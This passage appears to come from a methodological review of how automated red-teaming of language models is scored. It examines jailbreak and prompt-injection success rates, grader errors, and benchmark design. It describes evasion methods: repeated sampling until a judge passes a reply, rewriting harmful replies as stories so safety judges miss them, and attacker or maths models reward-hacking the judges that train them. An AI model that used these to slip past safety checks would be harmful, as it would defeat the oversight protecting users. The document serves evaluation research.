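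*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instruction compliance, which is whether the target did what the request asked, from harmful consequence, which is whether the output could do harm. An RBR measures compliance, while a moderation classifier detects harmful text, which is at best a sign of harmful consequences. A jailbreak grader has to weigh the two, and few papers explain how theirs does it. Of the 76 red-teaming papers Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported attack success rates, but only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none.

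Success is more clearly defined for prompt injection, which has no generic grader, than for the task that has one. Beutel and colleagues hold that following any planted instruction is misbehaviour, and if so, the grader only has to judge whether the model complied.

### One success in 392 tries

Even with the same goals and the same grader, two success rates can differ because researchers counted successes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, in which Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of goals and an older method, GCG, on 31%. The experimenters generated one response per goal for GCG. For Generation Exploitation, they generated 392 for each goal (eight under each of 49 sampling settings) and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge.

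This is close to asking whether at least one of 392 tries succeeds. If each try has probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. A goal that almost always fails therefore counts as a near-certain success.

Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per goal under each sampling setting to see how much the settings contributed. The success rate of a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The share of goals with at least one success rose as sampling became more random, because randomness raised the success rate of many goals from practically zero to a small positive value. They also sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In the study that published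 those requests, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but simple repetition is evidently a strong baseline.

RL papers on prompt injection also measure success in different ways. Beutel and colleagues average success over ten attempts per goal, while *PISmith* and *Climbing the Hill* also report the share of cases in which at least one of ten attacks worked. Converting one figure into the other requires the results for each goal. For example, an attacker that always succeeds on 35% of the goals and never on the rest has an average of 35% and an at-least-one rate of 35%. If every attempt on every goal independently has a 35% chance of success, the expected average is still 35%, but the at-least-one rate is about 99%.

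Whether vanilla RL or curiosity-driven RL scores higher could depend on how successes are counted. One rule averages success over all attempts, and another counts a goal as achieved if at least one attempt in ten succeeds. An attacker whose single template always works on half the goals and never on the others scores 50% under both rules. A more varied attacker with a 20% chance on every attempt scores 20% under the first rule but 89% under the second, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are valid, because average success measures how reliable each attack is, while at-least-one success measures what a persistent adversary could achieve.

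### How grader errors change a success rate

Suppose a share a of all attacks truly succeed. The grader passes some of these, and the share it passes is its true positive rate, TPR. It also wrongly passes a share of the failed attacks, its false positive rate, FPR. Successes make up a share a of the attacks and failures make up 1 − a, so on average

ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The measured rate always equals a only if the grader makes no mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still be unfair to one of them. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against both systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

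0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The judge's errors are mostly missed successes on the first system and mostly failed attacks counted as successes on the second. The second system looks less safe only because the judge misclassifies its outputs.

The same thing can happen with two attackers. In an invented example, both truly succeed 30% of the time against the same target. One was trained against the grader that now scores the test, and it has learned to elicit some failed replies that the grader counts as successes. The grader's false positive rate for that attacker is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.05.

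| | Trained on another grader | Trained on this grader |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Measured success rate | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Corrected with the first attacker's error rates | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The correction comes from solving the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978, and statisticians use it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same short derivation. Both papers estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a sample of outputs with known correct labels.

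The last row of the table corrects both attackers' scores with error rates measured only on the first attacker's outputs, which makes the false gap slightly larger than in the raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this mistake in comparisons of language models' accuracy. When a judge's error rates differ between two models' answers, a shared correction keeps the mismatch and divides it by TPR − FPR, which makes it larger. In one of the paper's simulations, a large enough mismatch made the shared correction worse than no correction. In a test on biology questions, where one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, a shared correction ranked the weaker model first with high confidence.

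Estimating error rates separately for each attacker avoids that problem but requires more labels, and the correction is still imprecise if the grader is poor. If TPR is 0.6 and FPR is 0.5, the formula divides by their difference, 0.1, so a two-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate.

Goal-specific graders add another complication because each goal has its own question, and some questions are easier to answer correctly than others. For example, the grader might have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 on goal 1, but a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.30 on goal 2.

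| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A, true rate | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Attacker B, true rate | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Attacker A, measured rate | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Attacker B, measured rate | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

Attacker B is better on average, but A scores higher. Each goal's grader treats both attackers alike, and neither attacker has exploited it. The order changes because a poor grader shrinks real differences, so B's advantage on goal 2 barely affects its score. Two attackers that are equally good on every goal would still get equal scores. A benchmark with a thousand goals would average out much of this distortion, unless one attacker were strong on a whole type of goal that the RBRs judged badly, such as styles of response.

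Counting a goal as achieved if any of several attempts passes the grader makes false positives worse. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed attacks, and the errors are independent, an attacker that never succeeds will still appear to succeed on about 40% of its goals when it gets ten tries at each.

### How often graders are wrong

In practice, graders' error rates can be large enough to matter, including those of generic harm graders. Wan and colleagues ran eight graders on identical outputs, including 1,040 responses to GCG attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of the researchers labelled those responses by hand and found 48 successes. OpenAI's Moderation API, which Beutel and colleagues used to grade jailbreaks, caught 13 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 45 other responses. The resulting success rate of 5.6% was close to the 4.6% from the hand labels only because the false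 alarms roughly offset the 35 successes it missed.

The API's errors also differed between models. It wrongly flagged 34 responses from Llama-3, of which 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It wrongly flagged only 11 from Llama-2. It therefore rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5% for Llama-2. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, although that gap was not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The models barely differed by the hand labels, at 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. One person assigned these labels, and 23 of the API's 35 misses were responses to requests for misinformation, a category the API lacks, so those misses reflect a different definition of harm as much as inaccuracy. The flagged refusals are clear errors, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the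 API scoring only the response.

The classifiers in Hong and colleagues' experiments made mistakes of this kind as well. For their attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, they print four replies with the toxicity probability the classifier gave each. Three are silly or false but not toxic: one explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor (94%), one saying that a child cannot do anything for a parent (85%), and one denying that college football is a real activity (51%). The fourth states that a Chinese cook has no personal life (88%), which a reader might find demeaning. Four chosen examples cannot give an error rate for all 196 reported successes, but they suggest that the count would shrink if people checked it, and they show that a generic grader can still be unreliable.

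*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on a larger scale. The team ran five attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 requests from HarmBench, and kept only the responses that the StrongREJECT judge had scored as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 (22%) were harmful, though it attaches that percentage to the harmless responses, apparently by mistake. The team compared four other judges with the human ratings on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time.

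The judges did little better than that. When the attack sent requests unaltered, HarmBench's judge correctly labelled 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold did not help. On Llama-3.1-8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. The lowest figure was for an attack that uses a judge's feedback while it optimises. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong, so agreement among them did not guarantee accuracy either.

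These figures do not apply to all responses. StrongREJECT had already removed the obvious refusals, which any judge would classify correctly, so the remaining responses were unusually hard to judge. But reported successes come from these same responses, especially when one flagged response in thousands counts as a success. Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest success rate in one of the paper's comparisons. After the team multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that people agreed were harmful, it had the lowest. The adjustment is rough because it ignores successes that the judge missed, but a drop from highest to lowest is hard to dismiss.

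Judges can also miss successes because of how a response is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 harmless human-labelled responses in other styles. A person who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table gives the error rates of four safety judges before and after the responses were rewritten as stories.

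| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, as stories | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

With half the responses harmful, HarmBench's judge would give a success rate of 55% on the originals and 39% on the stories. An attacker whose successes tended to be stories would therefore score 16 points lower than an equally successful attacker whose successes resembled the originals. The sample is small, so the change from 12% to 36% amounts to 12 responses. Eiras and colleagues also made changes designed to cause misclassification, and one of these caused WildGuard, the most accurate judge on the original responses, to miss every harmful response.

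The same grader could have quite different error rates on the two methods, even if neither had learned to exploit it. In curiosity-driven red-teaming, a novelty bonus pushes the attacker towards unusual attacks, which probably draw more unusual responses. Vanilla RL settles on a few attacks, and the grader may be consistently right or consistently wrong about the responses to them.

These studies all concern harm graders. A question like whether a text mentions winning a car should be easier to answer, but Beutel and colleagues give no error rates for their RBRs, so nobody can apply the correction to their injection results.

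### When the reward is also the yardstick

An attacker that trains on a grader also learns from the grader's mistakes. Early in training against a well-defended target, the grader can reward more failures than successes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks succeed. A grader with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02 would reward 90 of the successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures, so 69% of the rewards would be for failures. Random errors mostly add noise, but consistent errors teach the attacker to repeat the failures that get rewarded, and those failures count as successes if the same grader runs the test.

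The effect favours whichever attacker trained most directly on the test's grader. In Beutel and colleagues' jailbreaking experiment, that was vanilla RL, whose success reward was entirely the moderation score. That score was only half of the new methods' reward, so some of vanilla RL's lead of 7 to 17 points may come from the choice of grader. On prompt injection, one-shot prompting was at a disadvantage because it was the only method not trained on the RBRs.

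Grader exploitation is unlikely to explain the main injection result. If the single-step attacker's true success rate were still one-shot prompting's 2%, the RBRs would have had to pass about 31% of its failed attacks to produce the measured 32%. That error rate would be surprisingly high for questions about links and phrases. Grader error could more easily explain smaller gaps. The single-step and multi-step attackers scored 32% and 42%, and if both truly succeeded 32% of the time, a false positive rate of zero for the single-step attacker and 15% for the multi-step attacker would account for the difference.

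The missing arms would also have this problem, but in a milder form, because every attacker would train on the same RBRs. Nothing would stop an attacker rewarded only for RBR success from exploiting them. The similarity reward keeps the other attackers close to an example that states the goal plainly, which probably leaves them less room to exploit the RBRs. If plain RL scored higher, people would need to read a sample of its successes before believing the result.

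Beutel and colleagues warn about such "reward hacking" and mention "encouraging anecdotal evidence" that narrower RBRs reduce it, but they give no figures and call reward hacking an open problem. The idea is plausible, but it depends on each criterion being narrow. One example in their prompt for generating criteria pairs the goal of getting a particular senator's address with the criterion "gives an address", which any address would satisfy.

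Besides the 274 off-goal successes that their judge credited, Liu and colleagues describe how an attack can earn a false reward even when no response is misread. In one task, the attacker had to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. If it left the data out, the detector found nothing, and the attack would have looked like a success without a separate check that the data was present. Such checks also make mistakes. In a test on 800 cases, an older language model verifier reported the data as present in 13.5% of the cases where it was absent, and Opus 4.8 did so in 3%.

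Liu and colleagues note that a grader's error is not necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it, and they did not test how a better judge would change training. They tried possible replacements for Opus 4.8 as the judge. One, TypeSafe Jev, rejected 223 of the 274 false successes. Another, which they had trained on Opus's verdicts, agreed with Opus on 92% of new cases, but they did not run it on the false successes. High agreement with the old judge is weak evidence that a new one is right, since a model trained to copy a judge may also copy its mistakes.

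## Designing a benchmark in which every goal has its own grader

A leaderboard that averaged success over both of Beutel and colleagues' tasks would rank the methods strangely. Multi-step RL succeeded 86% of the time on jailbreaking and 42% on prompt injection, so its average would be

(0.86 + 0.42) / 2 = 0.64

Vanilla RL was tested only on jailbreaking, where it scored 0.96. An average across tasks would put it ahead because it skipped the task on which every method tested scored below 50%. Beutel and colleagues published no such average, but anyone who adds their results to a benchmark with an overall score has to decide how to handle the missing score.

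### Missing results

Filling the gap with an assumed score makes the ranking depend on that score. If vanilla RL gets a zero for prompt injection, its average is 0.48 and multi-step RL wins. With a perfect score, its average is 0.98 and it wins easily. The two would tie at an injection score of 0.32, which is also the single-step method's result, so an ordinary score could put either one first.

*What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) defines "common support" as the part of a benchmark on which every compared system has results. Huang calls a comparison unsupported if its average gives weight to anything outside that part. The alternative is to compare the systems only on the common support and state that restriction. Jailbreaking is the only goal for which both vanilla and multi-step RL have results.

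Some statisticians prefer to estimate the missing result. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that discarding data or ignoring tasks can bias a ranking. Their method uses ranks instead of averages. For each task, it considers every complete ranking that agrees with the known results, with the absent systems in any position. For each rival, a system earns points equal to the share of those rankings in which it beats that rival, so a certain win is worth one point. Applying this method to Beutel and colleagues' success rates gives the following points.

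| Method | Jailbreaking | Prompt injection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step RL | 3 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| Vanilla RL | 5 | 2.5 (absent) | 7.5 |
| RL with RBR and similarity reward | 4 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Multi-step RL with style diversity | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Curiosity | 1 | 2.5 (absent) | 3.5 |
| One-shot prompting | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Multi-step RL wins by a tenth of a point. Vanilla RL gets a third of its points from a task it was never tested on, because a missing method is placed in the middle on average. That guess decides the winner here, though it would hardly matter on a benchmark with dozens of tasks.

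Averages can mislead even when no result is missing. *Position* (2026) ranked 54 models on ten tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard run by Stanford, first by average score and then by score on each model's weakest task. No model made the top five in both rankings. Similarly, in Beutel and colleagues' results, the single-step method scores higher than the full multi-step method on average (0.605 vs. 0.57) but lower on the weaker task (0.32 vs. 0.35).

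A benchmark should give each task its own column, leave missing results blank, and exclude any method with a blank from cross-task averages. The drawback is that there may be no overall winner.

The table should also give a reason for each blank. Mazeika and colleagues left RL out of HarmBench because of the compute it required, so a group with a larger budget could fill that blank. Vanilla RL with its original reward cannot run on prompt injection, but the version with a goal-specific reward can, and it should have its own row. Zeros, such as those RL-Hammer and *PISmith* scored against GPT-5.6, are results and should count toward the average.

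### A second grader for the test

An attacker can learn the mistakes of the grader it trains on, so a different grader should produce the test score. Picking a more accurate training grader is not a reliable substitute. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on maths problems, with a language model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket. Lyu and colleagues predicted which of these flaws the model would exploit first from

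exposure = N × p × FPR

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is how often the untrained model produces the worthless answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. The flaw with the highest exposure came first in all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited anything. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

Exposure explains how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. On hard problems, the model exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.933 in only one. The first judge accepted the curly bracket on 63% of problems, and the second on 13%.

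The experiment was partly artificial. The untrained model almost never wrote such answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its fine-tuning data, and control runs without the planted answers showed no exploitation. A red-teaming attacker also has less control over what the grader reads, because the target writes the reply. But the model exploited the judges only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward. Rewards are similarly rare for attackers trained against a well-defended target.

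HarmBench was an early benchmark to use separate graders for optimising attacks and for testing them. Mazeika and colleagues forbid attack methods from optimising against the test classifier and offer a validation classifier for that purpose. The test classifier is a fine-tuned Llama 2, while the validation classifier is Mistral 7B fine-tuned on half of the same data. They also split the behaviours into 100 for development and 410 for testing.

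The test classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time and the validation classifier 88.6%. The test classifier made 41 errors and the validation classifier made 51, with 26 in common. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the classifiers are distinct enough to keep the test valid. The test classifier's figures fit the 600 examples they describe labelling, but 51 errors in 600 would be 91.5% agreement, so one of the validation classifier's figures may be wrong or come from another sample.

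That seems optimistic. The test classifier repeated about half of the validation classifier's mistakes, whereas two classifiers with these error counts would share only three or four mistakes in 600 if their errors were independent. An attacker that learned to exploit one of the validation classifier's mistakes would therefore have roughly an even chance of fooling the test classifier too. Using a separate classifier for testing still removes the other half of these mistakes, and it requires only one extra classifier.

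With goal-specific graders, using a different model to grade the test may help less, because the criterion itself can be wrong. Beutel and colleagues' criterion for a goal about one senator's address was "gives an address", so any model that applied it faithfully would accept anyone's address. The test grader therefore needs its own criterion, written from the goal by someone who has not seen the training version. This doubles the work of writing graders, and some goals will be so vague that the two criteria disagree.

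### Training on rubrics and testing with detectors

NVIDIA's *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, from April 2026, has the clearest separation so far between the training reward and the detectors used for testing. Its goals come from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses and has a detector for each kind of bad behaviour. The NVIDIA researchers assumed that detectors would be available for testing but not for training, so they used generated rubrics for the reward. Each of the 15 training goals, such as eliciting insults or software product keys, had a rubric of five yes/no questions. In the best configuration, the target model itself was the judge that answered them.

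Garak's detectors scored the attacks on held-out goals, such as eliciting malware or code that imports non-existent packages. For the trained goals, evaluation was less separate from training, since a larger judge applied the same rubrics.

| Goals | Test grader | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Same rubrics, larger judge | 33.89% | 85% |
| Held out | garak detectors | 20.87% | 29.35% |

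Training raised success by 51 points in the first row and by 8.5 in the second. The goals and the grader both changed between the rows, so the smaller gain could mean that the attacker's skill did not carry over to new goals, or that some of its success on the old ones came from exploiting the rubrics. The detectors could have scored the trained goals too, since those also came from garak, and the larger judge could have applied new rubrics to the held-out goals. These two extra scores would have distinguished between the two explanations with little extra work.

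For the held-out goals, 29.35% is a fairer headline figure than the 37.8% scored by the attacker trained against a different target, because the researchers chose the attacker that scored 29.35% on validation data before looking at held-out results.

On some held-out goals, both attackers scored zero because the automatic process that wrote their prompts had altered the goal, so they pursued a different goal from the one the detector checked for. Any benchmark with a separate grader for each goal can have this fault. A simple safeguard is to write one reply by hand that fulfils the attacker's instructions exactly, and check that the grader passes it.

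The NVIDIA researchers measured diversity as the average similarity between successful attacks on the same goal, so that variety among the goals themselves didn't count. The untrained attacker's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best of the trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks, without the usual trade-off between success and diversity. The diversity reward the researchers added, with the mixed results described earlier, compared each attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, whereas the curiosity method compares it with the attacker's own earlier attacks.

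The study's only baseline is the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same detailed prompts. This baseline is reasonable, given its 33.89% result, but the study does not include an attacker trained on a generic harm score or a curiosity-driven attacker. It therefore shows that plain RL can learn from generated graders, but not how plain RL compares with other ways of training an attacker. All of the study's attacks are direct requests to the target, so it does not cover indirect prompt injection.

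### Programs and language models as graders

A program returns the same result every time and takes almost no compute to run, but it checks only what its author anticipated. Garak's malware detector looks for any code in the reply, because deciding whether code is malicious is much harder. It therefore counts harmless code as malware, and it often misses Python and has no pattern for PowerShell. When the NVIDIA researchers used detectors like this one directly as the reward in early experiments, the malware attacker learned to get code from the target, whatever the code was for. They found little of this when they used rubrics as the reward, though they based that judgment on samples they had read.

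Programs can also apply a stricter standard than language models do. HarmBench's main classifier counts a reply as a success if the target clearly tried to produce the forbidden behaviour, even if the result doesn't work. For copyrighted text, a program instead checks whether the reply contains passages from the original. Success rates on copyright are much lower than in the other categories, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the stricter standard. The lower rates therefore may not mean that models protect copyright especially well.

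Programmatic tests can also contain mistakes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined five agent benchmarks and removed the tasks its audit flagged as ambiguous or partly broken. The average score rose on all five, by enough to affect rankings even when only major faults counted. The paper recommends publishing scores with and without the flagged tasks. In red-teaming, a check that can never pass would make every attacker look weaker and the target look safer.

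The main argument for using language models as graders is that they can check more kinds of goal. A program could easily check some of Beutel and colleagues' types of injection goal, such as including a link, an image or a set phrase in the reply. It could also check the answer to a factual question against a list. But it would struggle to tell whether a reply sounds like a pirate or urges daily exercise. Even the phrase check can fail, because a target might quote the phrase while warning the user about the planted instruction. A language model can recognise the warning if the grading question mentions that case.

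A sensible benchmark uses a program to grade goals whose success leaves a definite trace, such as a tool call, uses a language model to grade the rest, and reports the two groups separately. When a goal allows both kinds of grader, running both on the same replies shows how often they disagree, and people can then settle the disagreements.

Liu and colleagues already mix graders in this way for training. One target's grader checks for eight-word overlaps with a secret prompt, another uses a small local model, and others use a language model judge, but all return a number between 0 and 1. If the target returns nothing or the judge's verdict is unreadable, they give the attack no reward, exclude it from training, and track it separately. A benchmark needs the same rule because otherwise a target that often crashes will seem robust.

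### What RedRFT standardises

In *RedRFT*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for RL red-teamers. It covers five methods, including vanilla RL, Hong and colleagues' curiosity method and CALM. All use the same implementation of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RL algorithm, and differ only in their novelty rewards and in how they handle gibberish.

The shared implementation matters because small details can change the results a lot. Removing the KL penalty from the curiosity method made little difference, but also removing LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, lowered the method's score sharply. Larger batches made training more stable in most experiments. If two papers differ in such details, a gap between their attackers' results may be unrelated to curiosity.

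RedRFT also standardises how to measure diversity. Novelty rewards recorded during training are poor evidence of diversity because they are calculated against a history that keeps growing. RedRFT therefore recalculates each attack's diversity at the end, based on its rarity among all the run's attacks. But it reuses the toxicity scores from training, so the training grader is also the test grader.

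The RedRFT benchmark covers the same two tasks as Hong and colleagues and scores each with a hate speech classifier. GPT-2 is both attacker and target, and each result comes from three seeds. RedRFT includes no assigned goals or prompt injection, so it standardises the comparison only where a generic grader exists.

RedRFT could be extended to use a separate grader for each goal with little work. In its general design, the judge can read the prompt given to the attacker as well as the attack and the reply. If that prompt contained a goal, a goal-specific grader would fit without structural change. The diversity score would need more work, because it compares attacks across the whole run and would reward variety that comes from the goals.

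### A minimal protocol for prompt injection

A fair test of the two baselines on prompt injection needs at least four attackers: an untrained one, vanilla RL with goals, curiosity-driven red-teaming with goals, and the researchers' new method. The target should be weak enough that the untrained attacker sometimes beats it, so that training can start. The table lists the other choices.

| Choice | Reason | Cost |
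|---|---|---|
| Same starting model, prompts and goals, with some goals held out | Leaves the rewards as the main difference | Results cover one model and one set of goals |
| Same goal-specific success reward | A better grader cannot explain a better attacker | Baselines depart from their published form |
| Same budget of target replies and tuning runs | More tries find more successes | Puts slow learners at a disadvantage |
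| Success averaged within each goal, then across goals | Heavily sampled goals cannot dominate | Unimportant goals count as much as serious ones |
| Diversity among successes on the same goal | Excludes variety from failures and from the goals | Needs at least two successes per goal |
| Human labels for a sample from each method | Grader errors can differ between methods | A few hundred labels per method |
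| Several training seeds | RL runs vary widely | Multiplies the training compute |

The budget should count every reply the attacker gets from the target, in both training and testing. Tuning needs a limit too, because the curiosity objective has three more weights to tune than the vanilla one, and a researcher could make either method look bad by tuning it less.

Averaging by goal matters when goals have different numbers of attempts, for instance because some measurements failed. If an attacker succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts on one goal and 1 of 10 on another, pooling the attempts gives a success rate of 83%, while averaging the two goals' rates gives 50%.

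The way researchers generate repeated attempts can also favour one method. Beutel and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0, where an attacker always produces its most likely next word, so its attempts differed only because the prompt included the earlier ones. This favours an attacker trained on such prompts over a baseline trained only on single attempts. A fairer test would also sample each attacker at an ordinary temperature without the earlier attempts in the prompt.

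For diversity, a suitable measure is

D(g) = average of 1 − cos( φ(x), φ(x′) ) over all pairs of successful attacks x, x′ on goal g

where φ(x) is the embedding of attack x. This has no value for a goal with fewer than two successes. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts on each of 1,102 goals, with the same independent chance every time. At a success rate of 2%, only about 18 goals would have two successes, compared with about 1,063 at 42%. Huang's idea of common support applies here as well: two attackers' diversity scores are comparable only on goals where both have at least two successes, and the benchmark should report how many such goals there are. Embeddings also miss attacks that reuse one strategy in different words, so someone still has to read a sample.

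People can check the success rates by labelling, for each method, 100 replies that the test grader passed and 100 that it failed, without knowing which method produced them. They need to see the goal, the user's request and any tool calls. The true success rate is then roughly

ASR × (share of passed replies that really succeeded) + (1 − ASR) × (share of failed replies that really succeeded)

If the grader passes 42% of replies, and people find that 90 of 100 passed replies and 5 of 100 failed ones were real successes, the estimated success rate is 41%, plus or minus about 3.5 points because only a sample was labeled. This estimate does not assume that the grader treats all methods alike.

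Each grader must be tested on human labels that were not used to tune it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned on 15 code directories matched human labels there 80% of the time, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. Replacing human labels with a model's can also change which agent ranks first. On AgentRewardBench, a benchmark of web agents, Huang found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first under expert labels but GPT-4o did under labels from GPT-4o-mini.

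It is hard to say how many seeds are enough. The curiosity baseline's success rate on jailbreaking was 0.69 ± 0.42 over three runs. If the second number is a standard deviation, runs of 0.93, 0.93 and 0.20 would produce those figures, and none of them is close to the average. Estimating such an average to within a standard error of 0.05 would take about 70 runs, more than most groups could manage. With three to five runs, reporting every result, including those from runs in which training collapsed, is more informative than reporting only an average. Thousands of test attacks from one run cannot make up for missing seeds, because they all come from the same trained attacker.

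A benchmark also needs a rule for close results. Huang declares a winner only if the confidence interval for the difference between two systems' scores excludes zero and the difference is at least two percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, this rule left 39 of the 45 pairs among the top ten systems undecided. A prompt injection benchmark with a handful of seeds per method would probably leave many pairs undecided too.
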